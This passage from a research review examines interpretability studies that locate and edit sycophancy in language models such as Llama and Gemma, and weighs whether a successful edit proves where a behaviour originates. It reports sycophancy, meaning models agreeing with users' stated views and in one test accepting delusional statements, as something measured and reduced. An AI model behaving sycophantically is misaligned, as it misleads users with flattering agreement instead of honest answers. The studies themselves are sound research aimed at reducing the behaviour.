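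The improvement hardly extended to other forms of sycophancy. On questions about natural language processing, philosophy and politics that have no right or wrong answer, pinpoint tuning reduced Llama-2-13B's average agreement with the user's stated view from 83.5 to 81.3 per cent, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 80.7. Both methods trained the model on bare challenges. In Llama-3.1-8B, responses to bare challenges depend on different early attention heads from responses to stated opinions.

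### Editing MLP weights

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, target MLPs instead of heads. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They train a probe to recognise sycophancy from these features, then convert its weights into scores for what they call neurons. Finally, they fine-tune Gemma-2 on non-sycophantic replies, updating only the top-scoring 3 per cent. There is one score for each number in the MLP's input vector, so the "neurons" may be coordinates of that vector rather than units inside the MLP.

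The table gives the percentage of replies that matched the user's view on the same three sets of opinion questions. A model choosing at random between the two replies would score about 50%.

| Model | Training | Language processing | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | none | 91.3 | 90.4 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | pinpoint tuning | 89.8 | 90.4 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | selected neurons | 50.0 | 50.2 | 79.6 |
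| Gemma-2-9B | none | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | pinpoint tuning | 98.7 | 99.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | selected neurons | 83.4 | 60.8 | 86.1 |

Agreement fell sharply on two of the sets but rose on political questions in both models, although O'Brien and colleagues claim a reduction on all three. Both models also became somewhat more accepting of delusional statements in another test. The smaller model's scores of 50 could mean that its answers no longer depend on the user's view, or that it no longer answers sensibly, perhaps because it favours one answer position. A test of general ability could have separated these possibilities, but the paper reports none.

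Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, claims a far more concentrated mechanism and edits weights without any training. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one direction in the input and writes another:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

The numbers $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ give the strength of each component, in descending order. Noël reports that in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, shrinking the dominant component of a single MLP matrix steadily reduced sycophancy, while enlarging it made the model sycophantic on neutral prompts. The weights alone are enough to identify which layer to target. Gemma-4-E2B-it became less sycophantic and better at reasoning, but aggressive shrinking caused trade-offs with other capabilities.

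One MLP matrix can't contain the whole mechanism, because only attention heads can move the user's opinion to the token position where the model answers. The matrix might amplify the opinion once it arrives, or it might affect something more general, such as a preference for agreeable replies. The strongest component of a matrix probably contributes to much of what the layer does, which would also explain why strong compression has side effects.

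### Does a successful edit confirm the diagnosis?

The success of a targeted edit doesn't prove that researchers have found the source of a behaviour. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of factual knowledge, such experiments alone don't show that editing the chosen component is necessary or the best option.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether editing a model can show where a behaviour is located, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama. They used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 heads and steered them towards truthful answers. Steering these heads worked much better than steering random ones, which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right heads. They then looked for the best possible edit at each location, using IPO to train small changes that favoured truthful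 answers over false ones and could act only through the chosen heads.

With these optimised edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer, but so did many sets of 16 random heads. The researchers then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of them, none with a high probe score, worked as well as the full training. The earlier advantage of the selected heads had come largely from the steering method, which takes its directions from the same activations that the probes use.

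Training a component can be enough to change a behaviour even if the behaviour does not come from that component. Later layers respond to whatever a head writes, so training can often find some output from the head that changes the final answer. In pinpoint tuning, the selected heads did somewhat better than random ones, so the choice of heads mattered to some degree.

Training selected heads, selected MLP weights or small additions to the attention matrices reduced sycophancy, and so did shrinking part of one MLP matrix. Because changes in so many places worked, a successful change doesn't show that sycophancy originates in the component that was changed. Patching the unedited model is better evidence of where it originates, because patching tests a component with the output it normally produces rather than one created by further training.
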